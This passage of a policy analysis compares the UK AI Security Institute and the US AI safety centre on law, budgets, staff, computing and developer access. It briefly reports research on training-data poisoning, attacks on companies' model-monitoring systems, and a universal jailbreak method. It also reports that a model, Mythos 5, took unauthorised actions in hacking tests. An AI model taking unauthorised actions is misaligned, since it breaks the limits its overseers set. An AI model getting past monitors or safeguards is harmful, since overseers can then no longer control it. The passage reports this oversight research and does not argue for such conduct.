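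Burnham has so far preferred to seek an international agreement. His government is passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Power station operators would then have a stricter reporting duty than developers of AI models that could help someone attack a power station.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, want to go much further than giving the institute powers. In September they asked Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. The government called the bill the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Supporters of a ban also have a reason to want stronger testing powers, because somebody would have to check whether companies were complying.

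A law could also make the institute more accountable. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for a confirmed date. If Parliament gave the institute the power to inspect companies, the same law could require its directors to appear before MPs and explain how they had used that power.

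## How far do money, staff and access to models limit each portfolio?

The UK institute's planned annual budget is about eight times the US centre's, and in October 2026 the Treasury promised the institute more money. The US centre's research changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026 while its budget stayed at about $10 million, so money can't be the main reason for that change. Whatever their budgets, both bodies need a company's consent to test an unreleased closed model.

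### The two budgets

In April 2023, ministers announced £100 million for the British taskforce. Part of it was for infrastructure and for AI in public services, so the total is a poor guide to what the research cost. DSIT (2025) later published planned budgets for each financial year (April to March).

| Date of figure | Body | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK taskforce | £100 million | Initial sum |
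| October 2025 | UK institute | £66 million | 2025/26 |
| October 2025 | UK institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year |
| October 2026 | UK institute | £120 million extra | Not stated |
| November 2026 | US centre | $10 million | Each year |

The £240 million came from the 2025 Spending Review, which set government budgets for several years, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT intended it to "maintain current operations", but it meant a cash cut of 9% in the first year and no increase for the next three, while DSIT's overall research budget was due to grow faster than prices.

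DSIT called its figures a guide and said it could move money between programmes. DSIT has since been broken up, and the Cabinet Office did not mention the budget when it took over the institute in July 2026. In mid-2026 the institute still gave its funding as £66 million a year, which was DSIT's figure for the year that had just ended. The institute may have received more than DSIT planned, or the number may have been out of date.

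HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), a few days before the Budget. Neither that announcement nor Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) gives a period for the money. The Treasury did give an annual figure, £10 million, for research on AI and jobs in the same package.

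If the institute spreads the money over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If it has to spend it all in one year, its budget will be £180 million that year and then return to £60 million. A one-year sum would suit computing and outside contracts much better than permanent staff.

The Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, put the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. The exchange rate needed to check this comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound:

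- £60 million × 1.34 = about $80 million
- $80 million ÷ $10 million = 8

The ratio is therefore right for the budget DSIT had planned, but it leaves out the Treasury's new money, which had been announced two weeks before the story came out. At £100 million a year, the UK institute would have about 13 times as much money as the US centre.

These budgets exclude the help that both bodies get from security agencies and the classified tests that American agencies run. The two governments' total testing capacity could therefore differ by much less than eightfold, and the US could even have more.

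### Staff and pay

The British taskforce started with one frontier AI researcher. The AI Security Institute says it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, and that its technical team had grown to more than 30 by May 2024. In October 2026 Narayan put the number at "over a hundred exceptional technical experts".

The Associated Press calls the US centre "tiny" and reports departures, but gives no headcount. The budgets allow a rough estimate. The UK institute's planned funding comes to at most $800,000 a year per technical expert, including computing, support staff and all other costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 12 experts at the US centre. The real number could be higher if the centre spends less on computing or borrows staff from elsewhere in NIST.

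Pay seriously limits the US government's ability to hire AI researchers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap that applies to most federal workers, and they pay senior researchers at least five times the cap. Some researchers own shares in the companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them. Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment.

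A larger budget would not remove these rules. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposed a separate laboratory, which the Commerce Department would fund and an outside organisation would run. It could pay more than the civil service and recruit more quickly. The smallest version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the centre's budget. Similar laboratories have taken about 18 months to set up, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

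The federation also argued that good researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to work on important problems and publish the results, citing people who had left companies for universities. If this is right, the US centre lost one of its few advantages in recruitment when its public reports stopped. The UK institute, which has kept publishing, has recruited well despite its lower pay.

OpenAI, whose models the US centre tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

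### Computing

Neither institute could afford to develop its own frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that creating an industry-scale model from scratch costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so one attempt could use up the UK institute's annual budget. Researchers who want to study how a frontier model's early training affects its behaviour must work with a company or experiment on much smaller models.

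Testing someone else's model is far cheaper than training one, but the federation still expects serious work to need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. That would take a large share of the US centre's $10 million. DSIT's plan does not separate the UK institute's spending on computing from its spending on salaries, so it is hard to say how much computing its researchers have.

Good tests are also becoming more expensive. An AI agent often does better if it can work for longer, but that uses more computing. In mid-2026 the UK institute reported that raising its limit on computing changed how capable the agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A tester who can't pay for long runs may therefore underestimate the abilities of the models that most need testing.

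Limited computing power has affected the UK institute's hacking estimates and the US centre's scores on a software test. The UK institute's researchers have since released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. It saves money on easy measurements but does not shorten long hacking tasks.

Companies may supply more of the computing in future. In the October package, the Treasury announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At their maximum, the credits would be worth more than three years of the UK institute's planned budget. If ministers fund more research this way, they will depend on AI companies to cover the cost of running models as well as to permit testing.

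### What the companies share

Developers share early versions of their models, sometimes without the usual filters, under voluntary agreements. The agreements don't guarantee that every model will arrive in time for a thorough test.

| Developer | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agreement in August 2024, later renegotiated | Joint work on model security; early versions of several Claude models |
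| OpenAI | Agreement in August 2024, later renegotiated | Joint work on model security; o1 before its release |
| Google | Agreement on pre-deployment testing, May 2026 | Research memorandum with Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Agreement on pre-deployment testing, May 2026 | Work on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience, May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement on pre-deployment testing, May 2026 | None listed on the institute's blog |

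The British arrangements cover a wider range of research than the US agreements, which are mainly about testing models. The UK institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, and found that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. In February 2026 it began a partnership with the AI voice company ElevenLabs on the security and social effects of AI voices. The institute has also attacked the systems that frontier companies use internally to monitor their models.

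This research gives companies a reason to cooperate, because it gives them expert help finding their own weaknesses. It probably also makes the institute more interested in problems that companies want solved. For example, a study of data poisoning is more useful to Anthropic than a study of the jobs its models replace would be, because it helps the company protect those models.

If a developer refuses to share a model, the UK institute's researchers can test only the public version after its release, probably with all the filters on. Any problems they find then can't be fixed before customers get the model. The Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model suggests that this risk is real.

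US agreements are voluntary too, but the government has other ways to put pressure on companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's export controls, for example, led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse a request from his department. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check what they do.

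If developers refused access, some kinds of research would suffer much more than others. The institutes need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, to measure what it can do without filters, or to attack a company's internal monitoring. They need no special access to test open-weight models, work on the theory of alignment, or run persuasion experiments with models already on sale. A complete loss of access would therefore do the most damage to the UK institute's security work, which ministers have emphasised since they renamed the institute.

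### Does the small budget explain the American programme?

One might expect a small organisation to prefer short assessments of publicly available models to long research programmes, and the US centre's recent output fits that expectation. Its five assessments of Chinese models needed no agreement with a developer, and it has published nothing like the British persuasion study, which had almost 77,000 participants.

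The centre's change of remit explains its new choice of subjects much better than its budget does. In 2024, on about the same budget, it wrote detailed guidance for developers and tested two unreleased American models with the UK institute. It turned to Chinese models after Lutnick and the White House told it to assess them.

Short assessments are weak evidence that an institute lacks money. The centre's recent assessments went beyond quick runs of public tests, since it built some of the benchmarks itself. The UK institute, which is much better funded, also tests open-weight models.

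A lack of money may better explain the gaps in the US centre's research that have persisted under both presidents. The centre published little on alignment even under Joe Biden. But it had also chosen to spend its first year on misuse, so its budget is unlikely to be the whole reason. Giving the centre a much larger budget and the same instructions would be a better test.

The British evidence is also mixed. DSIT planned only to maintain the institute's operations, yet the institute published more blog posts in 2026 than in the year before, and many more about hacking. The portfolio changed despite a flat budget. But the institute has published no posts about AI's effects on society since June, which could mean that staff moved to more urgent work.

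### Does dependence on companies suppress bad news?

The UK institute's incident report, its study of GPT-6 Astra and its research on jailbreaks are evidence that it does not avoid offending the companies, even though relying on their goodwill gives it a reason to.

In February 2026 the institute published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems. Two days later, the institute announced that OpenAI and Microsoft were helping to fund its alignment grants.

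The institute may still soften some findings or share them only with the developer, and outsiders can't count the reports it decided not to publish.

In the United States, the record since December 2024 looks more like deference to developers, because the centre has not published a detailed assessment of any American model. There are two other good explanations for this: Lutnick's remit gave the centre more reason to write about foreign models, and White House officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing. The centre also said in its 2024 report on Claude that testers had regularly broken the model's safeguards, which suggests that relying on voluntary access was not enough to stop it from publishing criticism.

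The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have changed since then, and the new terms could restrict what the centre publishes. The Commerce Department has deleted its description of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements, which makes this harder to judge.

Anthropic's reported refusal in September could be an example of a company punishing the UK institute for unfavourable findings. Two months earlier, Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions in the institute's hacking tests, but nobody has shown that the two events are connected. If Anthropic meant the refusal as a warning, it did not stop the institute from publishing its further study of Mythos 5 in October.
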